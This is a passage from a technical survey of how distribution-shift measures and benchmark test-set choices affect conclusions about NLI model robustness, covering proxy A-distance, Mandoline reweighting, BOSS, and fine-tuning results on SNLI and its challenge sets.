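The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess and has an error of ½, to 2, when it separates the datasets perfectly. (Kashyap and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, so their values stop at 1.) In the one-word example, the best classifier assigns "dog" to the training set and "statute" to the test set, but has to guess on "man", which makes up half of the texts. Its error is ¼, so the distance is 1. The result depends on the classifier, since a stronger one may find differences that a weaker one misses.

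The measure has a theoretical basis in a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), which Kashyap and colleagues cite. For a task with two labels, let *ε_S(h)* be the error of a classifier *h* on the training distribution and *ε_T(h)* its error on the test distribution. Then

*ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

Here *d(S, T)* is closely related to the proxy A-distance, and *λ* is the lowest combined error that any one classifier of the same type as *h* can reach on the two distributions. If the labelling rule changes, *λ* can be large, because no classifier can follow both rules at once. Estimating *λ* requires labelled texts. A related bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) more clearly separates the difference between the two labelling functions from the difference between the inputs, with one term for each.

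A small distance is reassuring if *λ* is also small. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a large distance allows for a high test error but does not predict one.

### Pokharel and Agrawal's test

Pokharel and Agrawal tested whether four of these measures track a model's performance. They used 12 datasets, three for each of four tasks: sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a text, and NLI. They trained a separate BERT model on each dataset and tested it on all three datasets for that task. They correlated each model's three scores with the distances between its training texts and each set of test texts.

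Wasserstein distance was the most consistent measure by Kendall's rank correlation, with the expected relation to performance for 10 of the 12 training sets. Wasserstein and cosine tied by Pearson's correlation, each showing the expected relation for nine. Jensen–Shannon distance did worst. Pokharel and Agrawal call Wasserstein distance promising but did not find a threshold above which data should count as OOD.

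Getting the sign right in ten of twelve cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation rests on only three points. A measure unrelated to performance would get the sign right half the time. If the cases were independent, it would get ten or more of the twelve right about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four such measures did so could be as high as 8%. In eight of the ten successes, including all three for NLI, Wasserstein distance ordered only two of the three pairs of test sets correctly.

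The NLI results are below, with accuracy in percent. Higher cosine and MAUVE values mean the texts are more similar, while higher Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon (JS) values mean they are less similar.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Cosine | MAUVE | Wasserstein | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 57 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.0035 | 0.43 |
| MNLI | WNLI | 56 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.0032 | 0.43 |
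| MNLI | QNLI | 54 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.0037 | 0.42 |
| WNLI | WNLI | 42 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.0032 | 0.41 |
| WNLI | MNLI | 26 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.0036 | 0.46 |
| WNLI | QNLI | 47 | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.0035 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | QNLI | 83 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.0036 | 0.41 |
| QNLI | MNLI | 43 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.0039 | 0.45 |
| QNLI | WNLI | 56 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.0034 | 0.48 |

A distance measure has little to predict in these results. Pokharel and Agrawal cut all three datasets to the size of WNLI, which has 635 training pairs and 146 test pairs. BERT reached only 57% on MNLI, compared with about 84% when trained on the full data. WNLI and QNLI have two labels, so guessing gets about half of their pairs right, and most of the scores on them are close to that. Only the model trained on QNLI clearly learned its own task. The MNLI model's three scores differ by at most 3 points, and each has a margin of error of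 about 8 points.

The distances are uncertain too, because they come from only 20 texts per dataset. By Wasserstein distance, MNLI's training texts are closer to WNLI than to MNLI's own test texts. The values range from 0.0032 to 0.0036 within a dataset and from 0.0032 to 0.0039 between datasets, so no threshold could separate the two groups. MAUVE's formula is symmetric, yet the score is 0.99 for MNLI's training texts and QNLI's test texts, and 0.66 for QNLI's training texts and MNLI's test texts. Within each dataset, the training and test texts score 0.97 against each other, so the difference is probably due to chance in which texts were chosen.

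Pokharel and Agrawal also describe averaging the scores of all 400 pairs of texts. If they did this for Wasserstein distance, they did not compute the formula above. An average over all pairs is the average distance when each text is spread evenly over all the texts in the other sample, whereas the formula uses the plan with the smallest average distance.

### Other tests of the measures

Kashyap and colleagues carried out a larger test and reached partly opposite conclusions. They correlated 12 measures with the loss of performance in 130 transfers between datasets, for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, and sentiment analysis. Four of the measures had these correlations:

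| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

No measure was best for every task, but Kashyap and colleagues recommend the proxy A-distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence and call cosine unreliable. Their findings may differ from Pokharel and Agrawal's partly because the two studies used different inputs. Kashyap and colleagues computed Jensen–Shannon divergence from word frequencies, while Pokharel and Agrawal computed the distance from word2vec embeddings, which are not probability distributions. A paper that reports a "Jensen–Shannon distance" should therefore state what it was computed from. Neither study establishes which measure is best for NLI, since Kashyap and colleagues included no task that depends on a relation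 between two texts.

They also question whether a dataset is the right unit. For most of their measures, a typical text was about as close to texts from another dataset as to texts from its own. A distance between two datasets therefore averages over texts that vary widely in how similar they are to each other.

A smaller measured distance between two datasets can come with a larger loss in performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned language models on one set of user prompts and tested them on another. A judge model compared their answers with those of a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test data. The average MAUVE score between random samples of prompts was 0.96. It fell to 0.54 between different periods and 0.61 between different groups of users, so the user groups seem slightly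 closer together than the periods. But the models tested on a different user group lost about 87% of comparisons, while those tested on a different period lost only 44%.

The design probably explains some of this. In the comparison across periods, both models trained on the same earlier months and one also had later data, whereas in the comparison across user groups, the models trained on data from different groups. Within the comparison across periods, distance and losses rose together as the gap grew. A distance may therefore be useful for comparing larger and smaller changes of one kind, but not for comparing a change of period with a change of users, or a change of genre with a change of annotation method.

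### Similarity of single examples

A test set usually contains some examples that resemble the training data and some that do not. In *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization*, Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020) therefore measured how similar each test example was to the training data. They trained ten models on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and tested them on SST-2 and on IMDb's longer reviews. As similarity fell, the models made more errors and became more confident in their wrong answers.

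Mishra and colleagues propose giving more weight to unfamiliar examples. If *S(i, j)* is the similarity between test example *i* and training example *j*, the weight of example *i* is

*pᵢ = a / Σⱼ S(i, j)*

where the sum covers only the *b* training examples most similar to *i*, and *a* is a constant. The WOOD score ("weighting out-of-distribution") is the sum of *Eᵢ pᵢ*, where *Eᵢ* is the model's score on example *i*. For accuracy, they use a simpler version with three groups of examples:

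*W = A₁ + 2A₂ + 3A₃*

*A₁* is the accuracy on the most familiar examples and *A₃* the accuracy on the least familiar. A model with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% on three groups of equal size has an ordinary accuracy of 77%. Its WOOD score, divided by 6 to put it on the same scale, is 72%.

The weights of 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary, and the groups depend on *b*. Mishra and colleagues note that accuracy did not always fall steadily as similarity decreased. They did not test the score on NLI, where it could miss important failures. For example, adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis of an MNLI pair lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by nearly 23 points, but the changed pair would get almost the same weight as the original because it is almost as similar to the training data.

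*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) ran a similar experiment on NLI. It trained BERT on MNLI's fiction genre, then sorted pairs from other sources by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the average fiction embedding. As similarity fell, the error rose in government documents, telephone conversations and *Slate*. The error fluctuated in travel guides, and on SNLI it fell, then rose, then fell again. Similarity to the training data was thus a fair guide to difficulty in most of these MNLI genres, but not in SNLI, which is a corpus of captions.

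### Estimating accuracy by reweighting

For most purposes, a researcher wants to know the accuracy on the new data, not the distance to it. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, estimate that accuracy from labelled data of the old kind and unlabelled data of the new kind. Their method builds on importance weighting. If *S* is the distribution with labels and *T* the one without,

*Acc_T(f) = E_S [ (p_T(x) / p_S(x)) × 1{f(x) = y} ]*

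Each old example counts more the more common it would be in the new data. The equation holds only if the labelling rule is the same for both distributions and every pair that can occur in *T* can also occur in *S*.

Nobody can reliably estimate *p_T(x)/p_S(x)* for whole sentences. Mandoline instead asks the user to write "slices", which are simple yes-or-no properties of an example, and compares how often these occur in the two datasets. Suppose that modal verbs are the only relevant difference between SNLI and MNLI, and that they appear in 1% of SNLI's pairs and 28% of MNLI's. If a model is right on 70% of SNLI's pairs with a modal verb and 90% of the others, its estimated accuracy on MNLI is

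*0.28 × 70% + 0.72 × 90% = 84.4%*

Only about 100 of SNLI's 10,000 development pairs would include a modal verb, so the 70% estimate has a margin of error of 9 points. Reweighting cannot add examples that the old dataset lacks.

For the real transfer from SNLI to MNLI, Chen, Goel and colleagues used nine slices based on the model's own output. Three record which label it predicted, and six record how uncertain it was. They tested the method on eight existing models:

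| Estimate of MNLI accuracy | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI accuracy, unadjusted | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Reweighting with a classifier that separates the datasets | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Mandoline | 3.6 | 5.9 |

With only eight models, the confidence intervals for the average errors overlap. Still, Mandoline avoided the very large errors of the other methods and ranked the models almost correctly, misordering only the top three, whose MNLI scores were within about a point of each other. Unlike a distance between texts, Mandoline can give two models different adjustments for the same pair of datasets, because its slices depend on each model's predictions.

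HANS was much harder because only 1.7% of SNLI's pairs with high word overlap are non-entailments, compared with half of the pairs in HANS. SNLI alone therefore contains almost nothing to reweight, and Chen, Goel and colleagues had to add 1% of HANS, with its labels, to the SNLI data. With a slice for word overlap alone, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Slices for likely non-entailment, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier that separates the two datasets reduced it to 0.6 points. The method can work well if the user already knows what has changed and has a few labelled examples of it.

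### Separable datasets without a loss of accuracy

Telling two NLI datasets apart is usually easy. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from SNLI and MNLI. Its AUROC was 99.7, which means that in 99.7% of random pairs with one text from each dataset, it rated the MNLI text as more likely to be from MNLI. This is unsurprising because the two datasets have such different sources.

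A result like this makes the bound on test error useless. An AUROC of 99.7 does not determine the classifier's error, but suppose the error is 3%. The proxy A-distance is then 2(1 − 0.06) = 1.88. Arora and colleagues' RoBERTa had an error of 9.9% on SNLI, so, leaving aside that the bound is for two labels, its error on MNLI could be at most

*9.9% + ½ × 188% + λ = 103.9% + λ*

The actual error was 22.1%.

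How easily a classifier can separate two datasets does not predict how much performance a model loses between them either. The same kind of classifier separates IMDb's film reviews from Yelp's business reviews with an AUROC of 100.0, but a sentiment model trained on IMDb lost only 0.1 points on Yelp. The Stress Test's length and negation tests are almost equally separable from ordinary MNLI pairs, with AUROCs of 100.0 and 99.9, but Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa lost 2.6 points on the length test and 28.7 on the negation test.

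The bound is informative only when the distance is small. If even a good classifier cannot tell two datasets apart, their texts are probably similar enough for accuracy to carry over from one to the other, provided the labelling rule is the same. However, a good classifier will be able to tell most separately collected NLI datasets apart.

It is better to measure fewer differences. The distance in the bound counts only differences that affect classifiers of the same type as the task model, whereas word counts reflect any change of topic. Mandoline's slices likewise leave out properties that the user considers irrelevant. Kashyap and colleagues' results also show that the proxy A-distance can predict losses when datasets vary in how separable they are. But the AUROCs among SNLI, MNLI and RTE are all between 96.7 and 99.8, which leaves little room to rank the pairs. MNLI and RTE are the least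 separable pair, yet the MNLI-trained model lost more on RTE (8.3 points) than on SNLI (4.4 points).

### Asymmetric transfer

Arora and colleagues' RoBERTa lost 12.2 points when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, but only 4.4 when trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. Jensen–Shannon distance, Wasserstein distance, MAUVE and the proxy A-distance are all symmetric, so each gives the same value in both directions.

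Some of this asymmetry comes from MNLI's harder test set. With the test set held fixed, RoBERTa scored 6.9 points lower on MNLI and 9.7 points lower on SNLI when trained on the other corpus. The difference between the two directions is now smaller and reversed, so the figures of 12.2 and 4.4 are poor evidence that SNLI prepares a model less well for MNLI than MNLI does for SNLI. A symmetric distance still cannot explain why the two drops are unequal.

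Researchers can also use a measure that has a direction. KL divergence is one. For modal verbs alone, with the same shares as in the Mandoline example, it gives

*KL(MNLI‖SNLI) = 0.28 log₂(0.28/0.01) + 0.72 log₂(0.72/0.99) ≈ 1.02*

*KL(SNLI‖MNLI) = 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.28) + 0.99 log₂(0.99/0.72) ≈ 0.41*

The value is higher when the test data contains many examples of a kind that is rare in the training data. Perplexity can also change when the two datasets are swapped, since it comes from a language model tuned on only one of them. A simpler measure is the share of the test set's vocabulary that also occurs in the training set. In Kashyap and colleagues' experiments, this share correlated with the loss of performance at −0.44 to −0.57, about as strongly as the proxy A-distance did.

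A directional measure still needs a definition of performance loss. KL divergence for modal verbs suggests that moving from SNLI to MNLI is harder than the reverse, which agrees with the ordinary accuracy gaps but not with the comparison on a fixed test set.

### Similar texts and similar reasoning

Two NLI pairs can be about the same topic without requiring the same kind of inference, and vice versa. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied which similarity matters for the errors of large language models. They gave 12 models 1,200 test pairs from ANLI and recorded which models got each pair right. They checked whether pairs with similar embeddings also had similar patterns of success and failure across the models.

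Ailem and colleagues found that pairs with similar text did not tend to have similar patterns. But ANLI also contains annotators' reasons for why a model might have failed, such as "the model might not know math", and pairs with similar reasons did tend to have similar patterns. Those reasons concerned the models that ANLI's annotators had to fool, but they still helped to explain the errors of much newer models.

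Ailem and colleagues suggest that text similarity failed to predict similar performance on ANLI because Nie and colleagues had worked to make the dataset diverse. If few pairs are alike, there is little similarity for a regression to use. On a dataset of news summaries, text similarity was associated with similar performance. The ANLI experiment compares examples within one dataset, so it does not directly test distances between datasets, but it does suggest that an embedding of the text can miss what makes an NLI pair difficult. Most datasets do not include annotators' reasons, but researchers could label a sample of pairs from each by type of inference and compare the proportions.

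Measuring the relation between premise and hypothesis automatically takes less work. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) uses Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. In that paper, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did best on the two datasets where premise and hypothesis overlap most. *MorphNLI* (2025) measures how accuracy varies with the cosine similarity of premise and hypothesis and with the number of words that differ between them. Comparing the distributions of such scores would distinguish SNLI from its shuffled version, even though the two have the same word counts. The comparison would not explain why BERT did much worse on one half of HANS than on the other, because word overlap is high in both.

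## How the choice of test set changes conclusions about accuracy

The distance between two datasets poorly predicts how much accuracy a model trained on one will lose on the other. Some benchmark builders therefore measure the loss directly and pick test sets on which a model does badly. This makes the benchmark difficult, but it also means that the drop in accuracy it reports is partly due to how the test sets were chosen.

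### Test sets chosen because accuracy falls

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built BOSS, a benchmark with one training dataset and three OOD test sets for each of five tasks. They thought that earlier researchers had mostly picked test sets for their popularity. Some of those sets closely resembled the training data, and others were so easy that models could look more robust than they were. BOSS follows three rules instead:

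- The training dataset should be large and varied.
- The test sets should come from different sources and have low similarity to the training data.
- Among the remaining candidates, the sets on which a trained model loses the most accuracy take priority.

For NLI, they chose MNLI as the training dataset and considered seven others as test sets. To measure similarity, they turned each premise into an embedding, averaged the embeddings of each dataset, and took the cosine similarity of the averages, multiplied by 100. To measure difficulty, they fine-tuned T5-large on MNLI, where it scored 89.4%, and tested it on each candidate:

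| Candidate | Similarity to MNLI | Accuracy of T5-large | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 85 | 63.3 | yes |
| CB | 68 | 63.4 | no |
| SNLI | 47 | 87.3 | no |
| DocNLI | 35 | 75.7 | no |
| ANLI | 16 | 36.2 | yes |
| ContractNLI | 4 | 37.1 | yes |
| BioNLI | 2 | 77.6 | no |

CB's premises contain an embedded clause, which serves as the hypothesis. DocNLI has whole documents as premises, and BioNLI has text from biomedical abstracts.

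Yuan and colleagues left out CB and SNLI as too similar to MNLI, and BioNLI and DocNLI because T5-large lost too little accuracy on them. They kept WANLI, the candidate most similar to MNLI, because a dataset based on MNLI will naturally resemble it. That explains the similarity but doesn't make WANLI more distinct. In practice, accuracy counted for more than similarity, since the benchmark omits BioNLI, the least similar candidate, and consists of the three datasets with the lowest accuracy. BioNLI and DocNLI also seem easier partly because they have only two labels.

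### The circularity

How badly MNLI models do on other data depends heavily on the test sets. T5-large averages 45.5% on the three NLI sets in BOSS, 44 points below its MNLI score, and 76.0% on the four sets that Yuan and colleagues left out, 13 points below its MNLI score.

If a researcher counts a test set as OOD only when accuracy falls on it, the claim that models do worse on OOD data is true by definition, and no experiment could contradict it. In BOSS, a large drop is a reason to include a test set, though it isn't part of Yuan and colleagues' definition of OOD. Selecting sets this way still has much the same effect on the benchmark's averages, so the 44-point loss partly reflects how strictly they selected test sets.

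To find out whether models do worse on OOD data, a researcher needs a definition of OOD that doesn't depend on accuracy. Under the other-dataset definition, for example, all seven candidates are OOD for a model trained on MNLI. T5-large averages 62.9% on them, about 26 points below its MNLI score. The definition doesn't guarantee this drop, so the result is evidence about transfer from MNLI, although it still depends on which datasets people happened to build.

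Researchers can still use BOSS to study questions that its selection did not settle, such as whether a training method improves accuracy on these sets. Comparisons between different kinds of model are less reliable, because Yuan and colleagues selected sets on which T5-large did badly, which favors models that make different mistakes. They conclude that smaller fine-tuned models are better on in-distribution data, while large language models with examples in the prompt are better on OOD data. In NLI, the second finding holds for two of the three test sets. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with MNLI examples in its prompt, beat T5-large by 15 points on ANLI and 18 on ContractNLI, but scored 10 points lower on WANLI.

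### Are easy test sets worth keeping?

Yuan and colleagues defend hard test sets on the grounds that easy ones overestimate robustness and soon stop being useful. This argument has some merit. A model that scores 89.4% on MNLI and 87.3% on SNLI has almost no gap left to close, so testing on these datasets can hardly show whether a method for closing gaps works.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked whether models still lose accuracy on the field's usual test sets. From 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, they collected 101 combinations of a training set and a test set, covering six types of task. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, repeating each run with three random seeds. For 14 combinations with an OOD test set, meaning one from a different source than the training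 set, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD set. Gupta and colleagues advise against further robustness research on these combinations.

Only one of 19 models has to succeed to meet the criterion, so meeting it shows that a model can avoid the loss, but most of the 19 may not. In NLI, models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI and mismatched MNLI, two of the OOD tests in *GLUE-X*, but struggled on DNLI, a dataset of sentences from dialogues.

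Challenge sets gave more trouble. Gupta and colleagues considered only models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy and reported the best score on each set:

| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Loss from in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | 66.0 / 53.5 / 49.6 | 26.1 / 38.6 / 42.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| SNLI CAD | 82.9 | 9.2 |
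| SNLI-hard | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| MNLI-hard, matched / mismatched | 88.4 / 88.2 | 3.0 / 3.3 |
| Breaking NLI | 97.9 | −6.7 |

SNLI CAD contains SNLI pairs that people edited slightly to change the label, and Breaking NLI tests simple inferences about word meanings. Some of the Stress Test also remained hard.

The results for MNLI-hard show another problem with defining OOD data by a drop in accuracy. Utama and colleagues' BERT lost more than 7 points on each part of MNLI-hard, while the best model here lost about 3. If the drop keeps shrinking, MNLI-hard will stop being OOD under that definition, even though its pairs will be the same.

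Moving on to harder test sets makes sense for someone developing a new method, but it makes progress harder to judge. If researchers keep replacing the sets that models have mastered, they will keep reporting large gaps however much the models improve, so measuring improvement requires keeping the old sets too.

Very hard test sets can also be uninformative, because scores close to guessing are weak evidence about a model. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of their models, the amount of training data, the length of training and the number of parameters they tuned. In most tasks other than NLI, OOD accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy. On all three NLI sets, it first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap, which lower OOD accuracy, and later learn more of the task itself. This is plausible, but OOD accuracy on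 ANLI stays between roughly 28% and 38%, and guessing would get 33%.

On ContractNLI, two models without fine-tuning, T0-3B and T5-3B, both scored exactly 46.29%. Presumably both gave every pair the same label, and that label is correct for 46.29% of the test set. If so, the fine-tuned T5-large, at 37.1%, did worse than a program that always gives that label.

The choice of test set also changes conclusions about EDA, a method that creates extra training examples by making small random changes to the words. EDA would look successful if tested only on ContractNLI, where it raised accuracy from 37.06% to 46.25%, one of the largest gains of any method in the NLI tests. But it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 89.4% to 65.6%, and on WANLI from 63.3% to 46.4%. The new ContractNLI score is also almost exactly what a model would get by giving every example the same label, so the model was probably doing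 nearly that.

### Fine-tuning that helps on one group of sets and hurts on another

The clearest example of a conclusion that depends on the test sets comes from Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned two commercial models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and compared their accuracy before and after, in percent:

| Model | SNLI | Challenge sets | Standard sets |
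|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, before | 82.39 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, after | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |

Fine-tuning on SNLI lowered Gemini's accuracy by 11 points on the challenge sets and raised it by 2 on the standard sets. Both groups are OOD under the other-dataset definition, but researchers who tested only on the challenge sets would advise against fine-tuning on SNLI, while those who tested only on the standard sets would recommend it.

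The two conditions differed in prompting as well as training. Before fine-tuning, the models received three examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt. If the fine-tuned models answered without such reasoning, that could explain part of the loss.

The averages hide a more informative pattern, which appears when the changes in accuracy are listed by test set:

| Test set | Group | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
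|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | challenge | −11.0 | −7.0 |
| ANLI, round 2 | challenge | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | challenge | −3.0 | −5.6 |
| COPA-NLI | challenge | −7.4 | −16.5 |
| INLI, implied entailments | challenge | +0.6 | −26.3 |
| WANLI | challenge | −4.3 | −2.8 |
| MNLI, matched | standard | +2.3 | +5.1 |
| MNLI, mismatched | standard | +2.2 | +6.1 |
| FEVER-NLI | standard | −2.3 | −1.3 |
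| SciTail | standard | −12.1 | +0.8 |
| INLI, other pairs | standard | −7.1 | +0.5 |

COPA-NLI asks which of two events is the likelier cause or effect of a third. INLI includes entailments that a text implies without stating.

Gemini's entire gain on the standard sets comes from the two MNLI sets. On the other three, its average was 76.69% both before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini also improved on MNLI and lost accuracy on almost everything else. MNLI's construction is the most like SNLI's, so similarity to SNLI explains which models gained, and on which sets, better than difficulty does. Fine-tuning on SNLI seems to teach a model SNLI's version of the task, which helps on MNLI and mostly hurts elsewhere.

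Gemini's largest drop, 26 points on implied entailments, may be partly due to a difference in labelling rules. SNLI's instructions described a neutral hypothesis as one that "might be true", which also fits a conclusion that a text only suggests. INLI labels such conclusions as implied entailments, so a model that learned SNLI's rule well would get many of them wrong.

#### The 70% threshold

Stacey and colleagues call a dataset a challenge set if their GPT-4o-mini baseline scores below 70% on it. The baseline must be the fine-tuned model, because they count ANLI's first round as a challenge set and GPT-4o-mini scored 77% on it before fine-tuning. This makes the selection partly circular for GPT-4o-mini. Datasets on which fine-tuning greatly reduced accuracy are more likely to score below 70%, and the average for the challenge sets then shows that fine-tuning reduces accuracy.

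The grouping can also change with the amount of training data. SciTail is a standard set because GPT-4o-mini scored 72.6% on it after training on 10,000 pairs, but the model's score of 69.7% after training on 20,000 pairs would make it a challenge set.

For Gemini, the threshold comes from another model's scores. Applying the same 70% line to Gemini's own scores gives different groups:

| How to sort the 11 sets | Change on the harder sets | Change on the easier sets |
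|---|---|---|
| By fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, as published | −11.0 | +2.2 |
| By fine-tuned Gemini | −10.5 | −1.8 |
| By Gemini before fine-tuning | −4.2 | −5.1 |

When the test sets are sorted by Gemini's accuracy before fine-tuning, only WANLI and ANLI's third round count as harder, and accuracy falls slightly more on the easier sets than on the harder ones. The gain on easier sets disappears either way, because the easier group now includes COPA-NLI and ANLI's first round, on which Gemini scored above 70%. Over all 11 sets, Gemini lost an average of 5.0 points. Gemini did improve on the standard sets, but "fine-tuning helps on easier OOD data" describes that gain too broadly.

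#### Comparing models and methods

The choice between the two groups also matters when comparing models. DeBERTa-large, an older and much smaller type of model, scored 48.4% on the challenge sets and 79.5% on the standard sets after training on all of SNLI. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6% and 79.6%. Stacey and colleagues conclude that models like DeBERTa are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. The challenge sets support this conclusion, since GPT-4o-mini leads by 11 points there, but the two models are level on the standard sets. Three of the six challenge sets are rounds of ANLI, whose builders collected examples that BERT and RoBERTa, two models of DeBERTa's type, misclassified. This probably enlarges the difference, though GPT-4o-mini also led by almost 16 points on INLI's implied entailments.

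Stacey and colleagues' attempts to improve the training data directly test the claim that little can be learned from easy test sets. They first replaced some of the SNLI pairs with short, simple pairs written by GPT-4o-mini itself. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 83.3% on the standard sets and fell from 59.6% to 58.8% on the challenge sets. In a second method, they added SNLI pairs for which the model's predictions were uncertain. This raised accuracy on the challenge sets by 1.5 points, while the change on the standard sets was not significant. A benchmark made up only of hard sets would have missed the larger of the two improvements. Easy sets are uninformative when every model does equally well on them, but models still differ in accuracy on many of the sets that benchmark builders call easy.

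### Whether results on one test set carry over to another

Researchers often test a model on one OOD dataset and draw a conclusion about OOD data in general. This is reasonable if models that do well on one such dataset also tend to do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using OPT and OLMo2 language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and, during training, measured its accuracy on seven other datasets: whichever of SNLI and MNLI it was not trained on, WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS.

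A simple correlation between two test sets would be misleading, because accuracy on both usually rises as the model learns the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the part that in-distribution accuracy can explain. Let *sₜ* be the in-distribution accuracy at checkpoint *t*, and *sₜ(d)* the accuracy on test set *d*. They fitted a curve *f_d* that predicts the second from the first, and kept the difference:

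*eₜ(d) = sₜ(d) − f_d(sₜ)*

The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation of these differences over all checkpoints:

*ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e(d₁), e(d₂))*

Suppose that at one checkpoint a model scores 80% on MNLI, and the curves predict 70% on RTE and 55% on HANS. If the model actually scores 73% on RTE and 52% on HANS, the differences are +3 and −3 points. If the HANS score is usually below its curve when the RTE score is above its own, the partial correlation between them is negative, even if both scores rise over the whole run.

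Boglioni and colleagues found that accuracy on the same two test sets could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models, and neither training set produced a clearer pattern than the other. They conclude that a fair evaluation needs several OOD test sets.

Some of this instability is probably noise. After training on MNLI, OPT models scored between 46% and 53% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues give chance as 50%, apparently because they used two labels throughout. Near chance, the differences from the curve are largely random, so correlations between them vary from model to model. With so few training examples, accuracy also swung widely during OPT's training.

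The choice of test set can change which model appears more robust. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model scored 89.0% on MNLI and the largest OLMo2 model scored 87.4%. OPT was ahead on SciTail, by 74.7% to 53.7%, but OLMo2 was ahead on ANLI, by 68.3% to 53.0%.

#### Nineteen test sets

Using many test sets reduces the influence of any one of them, but the results still depend on which sets are included. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested models on 19 datasets: nine for NLI, six for checking claims against evidence, and four for detecting errors in machine-written summaries. They trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label and an explanation, using either SNLI with human-written explanations or the FEVER fact-checking data with explanations by GPT-3. They scored the models by macro F1, which weights every label equally, however common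 it is.

For T5-Large trained on the full datasets, the better training set depends on the test task. The SNLI model averaged higher on the NLI sets (58.4 to 55.7), but the FEVER model averaged higher on fact-checking (58.4 to 55.6) and summaries (57.1 to 52.8). The better training set can also differ between NLI datasets. The FEVER model led by 20 points on SICK, while the SNLI model led by 31 on MPE, where each premise consists of several captions. SICK and MPE both contain image captions, as SNLI does, so similarity of genre doesn't explain the difference.

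The gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy is misleading in this study. An OLMo model trained on 128 SNLI examples per label scored 82.8 in-distribution and 54.3 on OOD data, a gap of 28.5 points. The FEVER version scored 58.9 and 59.9, so it had no gap. Elsewhere in the paper, the in-distribution figures are 86 and 69, which would make the gaps 32 and about 10. The FEVER model was only 5.6 points better on OOD data. Most of the difference between the two gaps comes from FEVER's test set being harder. Even the FEVER-trained model did better on SNLI's test set than on FEVER's.

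#### Shared shortcuts

A model that relies on shortcuts can still score high on an OOD test set, because the same shortcuts may work there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied this in question answering. They ranked models trained on SQuAD by accuracy on each of five OOD datasets, and also by how much accuracy the models lost when known shortcuts did not work. The ranking by in-distribution accuracy agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.70. The correlation was much lower for two of the OOD datasets, at 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. SQuAD's own validation data was therefore a better guide to which models depended least on shortcuts than either of those OOD sets. The study did not test NLI, but NLI datasets also share some cues with one another.

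### Harder examples and noisier labels

A model may score lower on a second dataset because that dataset contains harder pairs or more wrong labels, rather than because the distribution changed.

Difficulty varies widely even within a single dataset. Stacey and colleagues tested their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on parts of SNLI's test set that other researchers had sorted by difficulty. It scored 97.5% on the easy part, 89.7% on the ambiguous part and 68.0% on the hard part. The gap of nearly 30 points between easy and hard is larger than most gaps between datasets in this field. Like MNLI-hard, the hard part is OOD in the strict sense.

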